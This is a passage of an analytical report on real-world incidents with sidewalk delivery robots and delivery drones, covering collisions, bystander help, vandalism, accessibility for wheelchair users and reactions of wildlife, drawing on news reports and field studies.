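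The Coco crash happened about two days after the Serve crash. As at Tolleson, a prompt warning might have prevented the second collision, but in this case the warning would have had to come from another company or the city.

### Snow, flood water and a railway line

There is less evidence on bad weather. Popular Science describes one video of a Coco robot submerged in flood water on a rainy day in Los Angeles and another of a robot spinning its wheels in snow. It gives no date or outcome for either. A photograph in Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) shows a robot named Satoshi in the Chicago snow that December.

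Snow is common in Chicago, and a robot stuck in it may have been outside its operational design domain. Flood water is harder to perceive, because a flat sheet of water can look like wet pavement and its depth is not visible from the surface. The Los Angeles video does not show whether the robot drove into the water or stopped and the water rose around it, and the two failures would need different fixes.

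On 15 January 2026, a Coco robot stalled on railway tracks in Miami. It was there for about 15 minutes before a train destroyed it, according to the AI Incident Database. Local reports mentioned no injuries. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot was not making a delivery at the time. Any vehicle can break down, but the location made this breakdown dangerous. Fifteen minutes would often be enough to alert a railway, so Coco's procedure for a stranded robot deserves as much attention as the part that broke.

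### Collisions with people

The man in the West Hollywood video was Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy. On 12 September 2025, a Serve robot repeatedly moved into the path of his mobility scooter. He accelerated to get around it, the robot braked, and he ran into it. He said his scooter had been malfunctioning since.

Serve said that a system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead made the robot obstruct Chaney. The robot then sensed a person close by and stopped completely, which Serve calls its "fail-safe state", and the sudden stop left him no room. Two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step to the same side several times in a row, and something similar may have happened here. People usually resolve this with a glance or a gesture, but the robot kept reacting to Chaney while he reacted to it.

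Serve says it designs and tests its robots to get around wheelchairs and other mobility devices, so it had anticipated this hazard, but its safeguard failed. The company's own account supports Chaney's complaint that the robot had blocked him, though some commenters accused him of staging the collision. Within days of the collision, someone also filmed a Serve robot in the way of a fire engine on an emergency call in Hollywood.

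The Arizona collision happened on 22 September 2023 on Arizona State University's Tempe campus. Trudy Perez, a 73-year-old parking employee, waited for a Starship robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot reversed and knocked her down. It moved forward a few feet, then reversed towards her again while she lay on the ground, and stopped before touching her. Van Buhler (2023), the campus police officer who responded, recorded a fresh cut about four inches long on her arm and noted that she had trouble walking.

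A Starship spokesperson told 404 Media that the robot had touched a pedestrian "at extremely low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle". The university's security video does not fit that explanation well. The robot had backed away from a vehicle entering the garage shortly beforehand, but when it reversed into Perez, Van Buhler saw no vehicle trying to enter and nothing else in front of the robot. The robot may have detected a vehicle that was not there, or one outside the cameras' view.

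Perez's lawsuit, described in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026), names both Starship and an unidentified remote operator. It alleges that the operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. Arizona law requires someone to monitor such a robot and be able to control it, so Starship's records should show what the operator did. The police treated the collision as an accident, not a crime, and the lawsuit was newly filed as of July 2026.

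In both collisions, the harmful movement resembled a safety response. Serve's robot stopped because a person was near, and Starship's, by the company's account, backed away from a car. Stopping and retreating are sensible defaults on an empty pavement, but they become risky when someone nearby expects the robot to keep going.

Conor Shannon, a cyclist in Jersey City, broke his shoulder and injured his head in a collision with an Avride robot. A witness said the robot had pulled into the street directly in his path, according to News 12's *New Jersey cyclist sues after delivery robot ‘hit-and-run’* (2026). Shannon is suing Avride and Uber, and Avride declined to discuss the case. His lawyer suggested that this might be the first report of a delivery robot causing serious injury. But Perez's lawsuit alleges severe and permanent injuries from 2023, and cases like hers are easy to overlook without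 a national register.

### A crowd of robots

On Monday 31 August 2026, a runner in Chicago filmed several Coco robots bunched together on a pavement. CBS News' *Video of Coco delivery robot swarm in Lincoln Park goes viral* (2026) placed the scene in the Lincoln Park neighbourhood. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco apologised and said that a "deployment error" had made the robots reroute at the same time as they left their station for the day.

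Each robot may have behaved correctly by itself. A blocked robot should look for another route, but if many do so at once, they can all choose the same one. Tests with a single robot cannot reveal this failure, and tests with three or four might not either. The danger to people was low in this case, though a wheelchair user would have had trouble getting past.

### What failed, and who established it

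The explanations for these incidents do not all rest on the same sort of evidence:

| Incident | What seems to have failed | Source of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Serve robot and bus shelter, Chicago, 22 March 2026 | Perception | Serve |
| Coco robot and bus shelter, Chicago, 24 March 2026 | Perception, then operator judgement | Coco |
| Serve robot and scooter user, West Hollywood, 12 September 2025 | Prediction of people | Serve, partly supported by video |
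| Starship robot and pedestrian, Tempe, 22 September 2023 | Perception or operator judgement | Disputed by Starship, police evidence and a lawsuit |
| Coco robots in a cluster, Chicago, 31 August 2026 | Fleet software | Coco |
| Coco robot and train, Miami, 15 January 2026 | Hardware | Coco |
| Avride robot and cyclist, Jersey City, 2026 lawsuit | Unknown | None |

Coco and Serve supplied the explanations in five of the seven cases. These explanations may well be accurate, and both companies admitted to embarrassing mistakes. But in Tempe, where police could compare a company's account with independent video, the account did not match the video. Investigators with access to the robots' logs could quickly determine whether most of the explanations are accurate.

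### The companies' safety figures

After the West Town crash, Serve told CBS News that its robots had made hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". Chaney's collision happened in that period, and so did the Chicago accident in which a man tripped over a Serve robot and needed stitches. Serve evidently did not count either as serious, but it did not define the word in its statement.

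Coco said the collision was its first of that kind in a million miles, but few of those miles can have been in Chicago, where Coco and Serve together logged nearly 30,000 sidewalk miles in 2025. Miles in a warm city with few glass shelters provide little evidence about how robots handle clean glass in a Chicago spring. The "handful" of incidents that the companies reported for those 30,000 miles is a better local measure. If "handful" means five, the rate was about one per 6,000 miles, but that count includes robots that people seem to have tipped over.

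Both companies also argue that robots are less dangerous than the cars they replace. Kashani said every robot trip means one fewer car trip. Serve told the city council in Glendale, next to Los Angeles, that 20,000 robot deliveries since January 2025 had meant 20,000 fewer car trips. The two companies claimed they can cut local delivery emissions by an average of 16%, according to the City of Culver City's *City Council Meeting Summary, August 10, 2026* (2026).

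Policy Options cites crash tests showing that a 60-kilogram robot travelling at 11 km/h could cause severe injuries, especially to children. But a 1,500-kilogram car at 40 km/h has about 330 times as much kinetic energy, so replacing cars with robots would very likely reduce deaths and the worst injuries.

Robot deliveries probably don't replace car trips one for one, though. Some customers would otherwise have walked to the restaurant or ordered from a courier on a bicycle, and a driver can carry several orders on one trip. The robots also need vehicles to move them. At the end of each shift, workers load up Serve's Los Angeles robots and take them to a depot, according to Fisher (2026), in *Glendale takes steps to regulate delivery robots as fleet expands*.

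Robots also shift risk onto wheelchair users and people with poor sight, who had the pavement largely free of vehicles, while drivers and cyclists may become safer. Comparing injuries per delivery for robots, cars and bicycles in the same neighbourhoods would test the companies' argument. Until someone publishes those figures, the argument is stronger in a suburb where nearly all deliveries come by car than in a dense part of Chicago.

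### Chicago and Glendale respond

Chicago kept its pilot programme running after the crashes. The City Council had authorised the pilot in 2022, and Mayor Brandon Johnson said it was "serving its purpose" by showing what needed improvement. The companies paid for the broken glass, which workers had replaced by Wednesday of that week.

Weeks before the crashes, Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward on the council, announced the firmest restriction, refusing to let the companies expand there. In his poll of residents, 83% of respondents strongly opposed allowing the robots, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. Robertson's petition grew from about 2,350 signatures in December 2025 to more than 4,000 in mid-April.

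In early December 2026, Serve expanded its deliveries to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). The pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council acts.

Glendale came closer to halting the robots, but many people misread its council's vote. In spring 2026 the councillors voted 3–2 on a moratorium. The vote was only to bring the moratorium back for a decision, according to Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*. Restaurant Business' *California city presses pause on food delivery robots* reported that the council had passed it, and Serve said it was moving its robots elsewhere. Fisher confirmed in May that the council had drafted a moratorium but not passed it.

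The councillors complained mostly about access and a lack of basic information. Some did not know how many robots there were or who ran them, and one had seen a robot with a missing wheel blocking an access ramp. Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program* reports that in July the council declined to impose an immediate moratorium and voted 3–2 to develop a citywide pilot. City staff had proposed a one-year trial in a limited area, with 25 robots per company. The council left the detailed rules for a later meeting.

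Toronto banned sidewalk robots from pavements and bike lanes in 2021. In November 2026, Miami-Dade County was considering speed limits, restrictions on idling and rules about where robots may operate (Cabrera, 2026, *New regulations could be coming for delivery robots in Miami-Dade County*). A limit on idling would address robots that block the pavement while they wait, but companies would need an exception for robots that have stopped because something is wrong.

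## Field studies of bystanders and vandalism

Police reports and news stories cover trips that went wrong, but field researchers also watch ordinary trips. They have seen strangers step aside for a robot, lift it out of a crack or move something out of its way. The robot then completes its delivery, and the company's delivery total doesn't show that a stranger helped. Strangers also block robots, poke them and sometimes kick them over. A closed test range has no bystanders, so trials there cannot measure how much a robot depends on their goodwill.

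### Who makes room for whom

Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, followed delivery robots on foot through two districts of Seoul, a central area with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day and a newer area of offices and flats on the outskirts. They spent a week in each, covering the robots' full working day, and interviewed people they met, including couriers, street cleaners and a woman handing out flyers.

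In both districts people consistently gave way, and the robots rarely moved first. When a person blocked the path, the robot sounded a car horn or played a recording of a polite request to pass. It did neither for a dog, a parcel, a banner or another robot. That rule is reasonable, since a parcel cannot step aside, but it means the robot relies on people changing course to get through a crowd. In the central district, where people walked fast, often on the phone, and seldom looked down at a knee-high robot, near-collisions were frequent. Cheon and Shin describe their findings as partial, because their main aim was to present the walking method, and they give no counts.

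Smaller American studies found a similar pattern. *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022) reports that San José State University students observed robots made by the start-up Kiwibot for 12 hours in autumn 2021, nine downtown and three at a shopping mall. The robots stopped often and seemingly at random. People then walked around them or turned away, and the robots moved around people much less often. In *Navigating Shared Space*, Marohn (2025) recorded 25 observations of how pedestrians veered, stopped or changed speed near a robot in West Hollywood, and called the results preliminary.

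Conditions strongly affect what observers see. For *Sharing the Sidewalk*, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) observed a trial of Kiwibot robots in Pittsburgh in the second half of 2021. They logged 25 hours of robot operation over 16 visits, keeping their distance so that nobody would associate them with the robots, and interviewed eight passers-by. They saw no collisions or near misses, probably because the routes were quiet and the robots stopped whenever someone came close. The trial conditions were also fairly easy. Many routes followed wide pavements, the robots never ran in heavy rain or snow, and the mapping phase ruled out much of one neighbourhood because its pavements were cracked, missing or obstructed.

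Campus paths in Arizona had many more conflicts. Weinberg and colleagues describe a study by Gehrke and colleagues, *Observed sidewalk autonomous delivery robot interactions with pedestrians and bicyclists*, that measured the time between one traveller leaving a spot and another reaching it. A very short gap indicates a near miss. Gehrke and colleagues found several moderate to severe encounters, in which pedestrians and cyclists swerved or stopped to avoid a robot. The 40 near misses in five days that Policy Options reported probably come from this study.

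*Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) uses the term "accommodation work" for the adjustments people make around robots. The researchers analysed six hours of video of two cleaning robot systems at a large European airport. They call one recurring difficulty the halting problem. A robot stops suddenly, and a person nearby stops too because they cannot tell whether it is giving way or has a fault. Then both may start again at once. The mobility scooter collision in West Hollywood also followed a sudden stop.

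The video supports the view that a robot can avoid collisions and still disrupt everyone around it, which a test that counts only collisions would miss. This also applies to delivery robots on the pavement, although they differ from cleaning robots and have to deal with kerbs and weather, which are absent in airports.

### Freeing stuck robots

The clearest rate of bystander rescues comes from San José, where Alexander reports that Kiwibot robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times in nine hours of observation. Bystanders freed or righted the robot every time, which works out to one rescue every 45 minutes on average. If robots needed rescue at random at that rate, about half of all half-hour trips would include at least one. Newer robots are surely more capable than the 2021 Kiwibots, but their makers' delivery totals do not show by how much.

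In Tallinn, the main difficulty was snow. Dobrosovestnova (2025), in *Inconsequential Encounters*, watched Starship robots there for one to two hours a day on four days in December 2021. Heavy snow covered the streets on two of those days. She saw people help the robots five times. In three cases, passers-by freed a robot stuck in snow by clearing a path with a foot or pushing the robot. Another person lifted an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing for a robot that was working properly but couldn't press it.

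Dobrosovestnova also placed three orders, followed the robots to her door, and collected 194 social media posts about the robots. Many people wrote that they had helped one. The posts suggest that her five cases were not isolated, though people are more likely to post about rescuing a robot than about walking past it. But in Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*, police describe a robot that was stuck in snow and had received no help from pedestrians. It freed itself just as an officer got out of the car, and the police then stopped the traffic so it could cross.

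Some obstacles in Pittsburgh would have been hard to anticipate in a test plan. On 5 November 2021, a vacuum tube lay across the pavement between a shop and a van. A robot twice approached it, stopped, turned around and rolled away. It got past when a construction worker lifted the tube. The software had behaved safely throughout, but it had no way to ask someone to lift the tube.

Later in the trial, Kiwibot's robots sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME" when they got stuck. Weinberg and colleagues found people more willing to help after that, although one woman freed a robot with only the toe of her boot and then jumped back. They concluded that the written message worked better than a siren, which people can take as a warning to stay away.

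In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such help is. They used the Wizard of Oz method, in which hidden researchers control a robot that appears to drive itself. On a university campus in Sydney, they repeatedly drove a mock delivery robot up to a puddle full of leaves and left it there as though it could not decide whether to continue. A pair of lenses on the robot opened, and anyone who looked in could read about the problem and tell the robot what to do.

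In 15.5 hours, individuals or groups intervened 29 times. Based on Yu and colleagues' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed during the study, or roughly 450 for each intervention. The true rate of intervention was higher because the researchers spent part of that time interviewing helpers and resetting the robot, but help was still rare. The busiest path had nearly four times as many people per minute as the first location, yet the average wait for an intervention was slightly longer, at 33 minutes compared with 28. People on the busy path may have been in more of a hurry, or may have assumed that someone else would help. The comparison is rough because the researchers also changed the robot's signals during the study.

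The researchers interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and walked on. Nine had not realised it needed help, and three were in a rush. The other nine understood it was in difficulty but did not help, mostly because it belonged to someone else or they felt unqualified.

Together, the San José and Sydney results suggest that whether passers-by help a robot depends heavily on how it has failed. Anyone can see that a robot on its side needs to be set upright, but one standing still in front of a puddle might be waiting for a customer. A company that relies on passers-by will therefore get prompt help with obvious failures and much less with errors of perception or judgement. Help also depends on the robot's weight. A woman lifted one of the 34-pound (15-kilogram) Pittsburgh robots out of a roadside verge by herself, which few people could do with a 60-kilogram robot.

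People in Tallinn disagreed about whether helping the robots was a good idea. Some commenters called it free labour for a company. Others argued that developers need to see every failure to fix it, and that help from strangers hides failures. The second objection is only partly right, since a robot's logs should record that it stopped, spun its wheels and then moved. Help hides a failure only if the company tracks completed deliveries and ignores what happened on the way. Dobrosovestnova notes that Starship's developers themselves want to reduce the robots' dependence on people.

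Rescues can also put the helper at risk. In San José, construction workers freed a robot that had become caught in wires at an active building site. They probably knew the site's hazards, but Alexander warned in 2022 that other people might endanger themselves by rescuing a robot from a building site or light-rail tracks. When a Coco robot stalled on a Miami railway line in 2026, bystanders had ample time to attempt a rescue before the train came.

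A company could learn some of this from Wizard of Oz trials long before its driving software is ready. In these trials, people encounter a remotely controlled shell on wheels, with a staff member close by, and the company observes how they react when the robot stands still or gets in their way. In an earlier study that Weinberg and colleagues describe, researchers in Delft, the Netherlands, deliberately made a robot ignore pedestrians, who had to move out of its way.

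### Children, dogs and curious adults

In San José, the most common reaction to the robot was to photograph it, and the second most common was to interfere with it. Often people blocked it by accident while looking at it. Others stepped in front of it to see what it would do, and a few kept doing so. Stopping is the robot's safest response, but it can prolong this kind of testing. In Pittsburgh, a robot stopped for a mother and four children, who gathered round it for more than a minute, and the smallest child asked, "Why did it stop?!"

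Two boys found another Pittsburgh robot that had backed up against a wall, decided it was "dead" and pushed it about two feet. They then ran to a second robot and stood in front of it until a Kiwibot employee came over. The eye shapes and polite phrases displayed on the robots probably encouraged the boys, who asked the second robot whether it could see them. A code on the lid linked to information about the trial, but the researchers never saw anyone scan it.

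Dogs caused trouble less directly. One woman with two barking dogs stepped off the pavement to keep them away from a robot, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. The robot touched no one and broke no rule, and its sensors may have recorded nothing unusual. An engineer who reviewed only the robot's path would probably miss the most dangerous moment of the trip.

In Seoul, adults handled the robots freely. They fiddled with the antennas, and in the outer district some opened the food compartments of robots parked outside restaurants. Cheon and Shin interpret this as a lack of settled manners towards robots rather than hostility. Whatever the motive, the customer's food is at risk, so a lock is a sensible precaution.

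### People who cannot easily step aside

Most pedestrians can easily give way to a robot, but doing so can be difficult or dangerous for someone in a wheelchair. In *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, and eight robotics practitioners. They then paired members of the two groups in four design workshops. The interviews and workshops took place over video calls, with images and videos of robots as prompts.

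All 15 participants worried about competing with robots for space on the pavement and for curb cuts, the short ramps between pavement and road. Some said they would have to back up, move onto grass or leave the pavement to let a robot pass. One pointed out that a wheelchair can sink into wet grass, and another asked whether she would be able to get back up after leaving the pavement. A picture of several robots together drew negative reactions from 14 of the 15. One man said he might knock over a robot that was in his way, so a company that classes every toppled robot as vandalism may be counting some that were knocked over by people trying to get past.

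A robot that stops may still be a problem for wheelchair users. Three participants said it could stop exactly where their wheelchair needed to go, and changing direction takes effort and precise manoeuvring, especially in a manual chair. But one wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, who met a robot on a crossing, liked how it stopped and waited, and rated it five out of five for safety. Both judgements make sense, because a crossing usually leaves more room to pass than a pavement or a ramp.

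The interviews cannot show how often such conflicts occur, because most of the discussion was about imagined encounters. But Han and colleagues describe at least one real case, in which a researcher who uses a wheelchair could not get safely off the road because a robot had stopped on a curb cut. The company briefly withdrew the robot after she posted about it, and some people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her.

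Ordinary street observation is a poor way to find these cases. Weinberg and colleagues rarely saw disabled people near the robots in 25 hours of observation, so the lack of conflicts in their notes is weak evidence that the robots are safe for disabled people. The practitioners in Han and colleagues' study said that robotics companies often address accessibility only after a problem arises. Curb cuts are common on city streets and wheelchair users are easy to invite to a trial, so companies could have examined this hazard before release at little cost.

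Nine participants wanted robots to announce themselves when they turn, change speed or approach. Others wanted a voice command or button to send a robot off the pavement, or a direct line to its operator. The two boys in Pittsburgh would be tempted to play with a button that sends any robot off the pavement, so designers would have to limit what the button can do. About 80% of participants were interested in using robot delivery themselves, so their objections were mainly to how the robots behave.

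### Children and a robot in a Japanese shopping mall

Researchers studied deliberate interference with robots well before delivery robots were common. For *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), Brščić and colleagues sent a remotely operated humanoid robot, Robovie 2, on patrol in a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, when someone blocked the robot's way, it politely asked the person to move. If that failed, it turned and went in the opposite direction.

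Some children repeatedly blocked the robot on purpose, and a few went on to kick or hit it. This happened mostly when they were in groups with no adult supervising them. The researchers used this pattern to build a statistical model that estimated the risk of abuse from factors such as how long an encounter had lasted, how many people were nearby and how tall they were. They combined the model with a simulation of pedestrians to find escape routes for the robot.

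Under the resulting rule, the robot kept away from people no taller than 1.4 metres, especially groups of them, and moved towards taller people, according to Elektor Magazine's *Robot Gets New Routines to Escape Bullying Children*. In trials in the mall, people abused the robot less when it followed this rule.

The study is a good example of engineers learning from the public. They observed a failure that had not occurred in any laboratory, identified the conditions that preceded it and changed the robot's behaviour before those conditions recurred. But the rule uses height as a stand-in for age. Many adults in wheelchairs sit lower than 1.4 metres, so a delivery robot with the same rule might mistake them for children and avoid them. The rule also relies on adults to protect the robot, and a narrow pavement may leave the robot no room to escape.

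### Attacks in Philadelphia

hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, relied on strangers to carry it from place to place as an experiment in how people would treat it. It had travelled through Canada, Germany and the Netherlands before it set out across the United States in 2015. In Philadelphia, vandals who seem to have been adults destroyed it and removed its head.

Avride's delivery robots began working there for Uber Eats in March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that within weeks, a pedestrian had sat on one during a delivery and someone else had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on it. Another robot had been in the city for 18 days when a passer-by kicked it over around midnight on a Saturday. Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley filmed the attack.

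The trolley's owner said the robot was still driving two hours after the service's scheduled 10 pm closing time. If so, it was outside its operational design domain, and the closing time may have been one of its better protections against drunk people. Uber did not comment on the timing. Police were not investigating either of the 2026 incidents, although they said people who damage robots could face charges.

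These stories do not show that Philadelphia is unusually hostile to robots. hitchBOT was a single robot, and the 2026 incidents became news partly because they reminded people of it. To compare cities, researchers would need to know how many hours robots spent on each city's streets.

### How often people attack robots

In the Pittsburgh trial, residents and Kiwibot's operators reported 17 incidents involving other people or vehicles. Weinberg and colleagues list 15 of them: seven kicks, three cases of people flipping a robot or throwing it into a dumpster, three cases of vandalism such as graffiti or a traffic cone placed on a robot, and two collisions, one with a vehicle and one with a seated café customer.

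Thirteen of those incidents were deliberate. The robots made about 1,400 simulated deliveries and nine real ones, so the rate was roughly one deliberate act per 108 trips. Counting any unreported incidents would raise this rate, and counting mapping journeys as trips would lower it. The rate also comes from one trial in a few neighbourhoods with no more than three robots running at once, so it may not apply elsewhere.

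The observers in San José and Tallinn saw no vandalism, and Dobrosovestnova's social media posts didn't mention any bullying. The observation periods were too short to show whether people there were kinder. If each Pittsburgh trip took half an hour, deliberate acts occurred there about once every 54 robot-hours. At that rate, a researcher who watched one robot for 12 hours, as in San José, would have an 80% chance of seeing none, and one who watched for 25 hours would have a 63% chance. The San José students also worked during the day, so they would have missed anything like the midnight kick in Philadelphia.

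Theft is harder to assess. None of the itemised Pittsburgh incidents was a theft of cargo, but nearly all the trips were simulated and the robots carried nothing. A trial with empty robots can show how people treat them, but not how many people would steal a delivery. The people who threw robots into dumpsters came close to stealing the robots themselves.

### Which forms of vandalism companies could foresee

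The Osaka study and hitchBOT's destruction show that vandalism in general was a known hazard long before 2026. The San José robots of 2021 had cameras, sirens and location tracking to protect against theft and vandalism. Residents could foresee it too. In November 2021, a woman at a Pittsburgh bus stop said as a robot passed that "not everyone will be kind to it".

The particular acts are much less predictable. A safety engineer might list kicking and theft but not think of someone putting a traffic cone on the lid or sitting on the robot. Longer lists would help a little, but people can invent pranks faster than engineers can list them.

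Preparing for the effects on the robot is more practical than preparing for each prank, because there are fewer effects. Snow, graffiti and a traffic cone can all cover a sensor. A kick tilts the robot, someone taking it to a dumpster moves it without turning its wheels, and a person on the lid adds weight. A robot that can detect those changes, stop and call an operator has a fairly simple form of open-world robustness, and it does not need to recognise the prank. Some interference would still go undetected. For example, the words "DESTROY ME PLZ" might not affect any sensor but could encourage the next passer-by to damage the robot.

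Cameras may well deter some people from vandalising robots. When a house painter in Pittsburgh joked about paying a colleague to urinate on a robot, the colleague answered that the robots had cameras and "they'll know if we touch it". But the cameras also worried people in San José who asked who could see the recordings, and a passer-by in Philadelphia called the robots "police surveillance bots". A company that advertises its cameras to discourage vandals may give other people a reason to dislike its robots.

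Companies knew least about how often attacks would happen in a new city, which they could not measure on a test range. A small trial can provide a first estimate, but only if it runs for hundreds of robot-hours and includes evenings, weekends and less welcoming neighbourhoods.

### Whether people get used to robots

Companies might hope that both the crowds and the attacks will fade as robots become familiar. To test this, researchers would have to count the same behaviour on the same streets over many months. The main field studies were not designed for that:

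| Study | Place | How familiar robots were | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weinberg and colleagues | Pittsburgh | New at the start of the trial | 25 hours over about six months |
| Alexander | San José and a nearby mall | New to most people | 12 hours in one autumn |
| Dobrosovestnova, first study | Tallinn | Still fairly new | Four days |
| Yu and colleagues | Sydney | None in the area | 15.5 hours |
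| Cheon and Shin | Seoul | More than a year of service | One week at each of two sites |

The best evidence that people grow used to robots comes from Seoul, where Cheon and Shin chose sites in two districts because robots had worked there for over a year. In the central district, almost nobody stopped to look at the robots, and people who worked on the streets all day were not bothered by them. In the outer district, however, people still stopped to watch, and children on their way home from school waved at the robots. The difference probably has more to do with the pace of the street than with how long the robots had been there.

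The campus in the Sydney study had no delivery robots before the researchers brought theirs, and they expected it to attract attention. Most people walked past without noticing it. Commuters who ignore a familiar robot have therefore not necessarily got used to it, since they may ignore a new one too.

Attitudes in Seoul also changed within a day. Office workers going to lunch complained that a robot was in the way, while those returning found it endearing and patted it. A researcher who visited at noon in the first month and at one o'clock a year later could easily mistake this difference between moods before and after lunch for a change in public opinion.

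Dobrosovestnova's project ran longer than the others. She returned to Tallinn in August 2022 and continued interviewing people there and in Cambridge, England, until October 2023. Interviews can show how people think about robots they meet regularly, but they do not provide a before-and-after count of rescues or kicks. In Chicago, the petition against the robots kept growing after their first year, though two broken bus shelters were a major reason.

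The robots' work would not necessarily get easier as people got used to them, either. People in Seoul were still giving way after more than a year, so that form of help seems to last. But rescues may become less common, since some helpers in Pittsburgh and Sydney acted out of curiosity or amusement, which could wear off. An operator that plans to expand should therefore measure how its robots perform when nobody helps them. Its staff could record every rescue and count each one as a failure, even if the food arrives on time.

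## Field studies of animals and drones

Biologists use small drones to count nests and survey herds, so they need to know how close a drone can come before it disturbs the animals. To find out, several teams have flown drones at wild birds and mammals and recorded the results. The teams wanted to protect the animals, so their studies contain much more about frightened birds than about damaged drones. They used research and hobby drones, which are mostly far lighter than delivery drones.

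### How often animals react

In *Unmanned aircraft systems as a new source of disturbance for wildlife*, Mulero-Pázmány, Jenni-Eiermann and colleagues (2017) combined 36 published studies with 17 of their own field campaigns. In 106 of their 167 records, at least one animal became alert, fled or attacked. Birds reacted most, land mammals less, and animals that live underwater hardly at all.

A field experiment in the Dutch Wadden Sea produced a much lower figure. Velilla, Hijner and colleagues (2025), in *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds*, made 1,492 drone flights towards ten breeding colonies, at heights of 5 to 50 metres. They recorded a disturbance on 7.4% of the flights, but counted one only when more than 10% of the colony was in the air. They chose that threshold because up to about 9% of the birds were airborne on average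 when undisturbed. A single gull taking off in alarm would count as a reaction in the 2017 review but not in the Dutch experiment.

The average also combines very different rates for different species. Common terns and Sandwich terns took off on 16–17% of flights, while spoonbills did not react to any of 277 flights. The true figures for terns are probably higher, because after a disturbance the team tried only greater heights. For example, flights at 20 metres always disturbed Sandwich terns, so the team never flew lower over them.

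Reactions also differed by location within the same species. Black-headed gulls ignored all 103 flights at one colony on the island of Texel but reacted to 5 of 15 on the more remote island of Griend. Common terns reacted to 6% of flights on Texel and 30% on Griend. Velilla and colleagues suggest that some colonies near roads and houses may be more used to human disturbance. A company that tested its drones only at the Texel gull colony would have badly underestimated how often the same species reacts on Griend.

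### Height, angle and noise

Delivery drones typically cruise at 150 to 375 feet (46 to 114 metres), according to the FAA's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026), which covers drone deliveries nationwide. That is high enough to avoid most, but not all, of the reactions in the Dutch experiment, where common terns took off when a drone was 68 metres away on average, and in one case 173 metres away.

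The direction of approach matters too. In the 2017 review, drones that headed straight for animals caused more reactions than drones that flew back and forth on survey lines, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Mulero-Pázmány and colleagues also cite two experiments in which birds reacted more to a vertical approach than to a horizontal one, perhaps because a vertical approach resembles a predator's attack. A delivery includes a vertical descent over a garden, where birds may be nesting.

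Mammals react partly to the noise of drones. In *Terrestrial mammalian wildlife responses to Unmanned Aerial Systems approaches*, Bennitt, Bartlam-Brooks and colleagues (2019) used two models of quadcopter to make 103 vertical and 120 horizontal approaches to seven species of large plant-eaters in Botswana. Most species reacted when the drone was less than 60 metres above the ground or within 100 metres horizontally. Zebra became alert when a descending drone was more than 100 metres up, while impala and lechwe (a kind of antelope) moved away only at about 15 metres.

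The animals often reacted before they could easily have seen the drone. Bennitt and colleagues think the animals heard it, and point out that the rotors sound like a swarm of bees. Elephants moved away from a drone 50 to 60 metres overhead but let one approach horizontally to about 20 metres. An animal that stays put may still be under stress. Bennitt and colleagues describe an earlier study in which black bears' heart rates rose when drones flew over, including that of one hibernating bear.

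These distances are hard to apply to Amazon's MK30, which can weigh 83 pounds (38 kilograms). Mulero-Pázmány and colleagues left out drones heavier than 25 kilograms because such aircraft usually fly high, but the MK30 comes down low to drop a package. Within the range they studied, larger drones caused reactions at greater heights. The Dutch team found no difference between its two models, but the heavier one weighed only about 4 kilograms.

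### Birds that attack

Breeding birds are less likely than others to flee from a drone, probably because they are reluctant to leave their eggs or young, and some attack it instead. *Drones as a tool to study and monitor endangered Grey Crowned Cranes* similarly reports that flocks of cranes were more likely to move away than pairs or families, and that families behaved much the same however low the drone flew. An observer who counted only departures could therefore rate nesting birds as the most tolerant, even if they were the most likely to strike the drone.

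The best figures on attacks come from studies of birds of prey. Spaulding, Gallego-García and Bird (2024), in *Conservation Letter*, reviewed 20 studies covering 31 species. In one, researchers flew drones 2 to 5 metres above the ground nests of Montagu's harriers. Females attacked the drone on 4 of 22 flights but never attacked a person during 19 visits on foot. In another study, female harriers attacked on 2 of 40 flights. With so few attacks, the difference between the two studies' rates may be due to chance.

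Most attacks did no lasting damage, but two destroyed or brought down a drone. An osprey destroyed one during surveys of 51 osprey nests in Canada. In Australia, a brown falcon attacked a fixed-wing drone that had passed within 10 metres of its perch, and the drone crashed. Neither bird was hurt.

Other birds of prey were much calmer. Surveys of more than 200 bald eagle nests in Saskatchewan, Canada, recorded no aggressive approaches, and Finnish researchers who had checked osprey nests by drone since 2014 had seen no attacks. In *Nest defense behaviour of four raptor species*, Junda, Greene and colleagues (2016) found that ospreys defended their nests most strongly and bald eagles least. During the study, one pair of ospreys left a drone hovering over their young and flew almost a kilometre to attack a bald eagle, apparently because they considered the eagle the greater threat.

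Delivery drones should face far less risk per flight, because they come close to nests only by accident, while these pilots flew to them on purpose. The only figures for a delivery service are rough and come from the FAA's *Environmental Assessment Central Florida Metro* (2025), which covers a planned Wing service. It mentions "a handful" of incidents in Canberra, Australia, in 2021, in which ravens attacked Wing's drones from behind, damaged the foam on the vertical tail and then stopped attacking. The FAA considers this relatively few conflicts for a large operation, but it does not give the number of flights, so the rate cannot be compared with the harriers'.

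### What the FAA predicted

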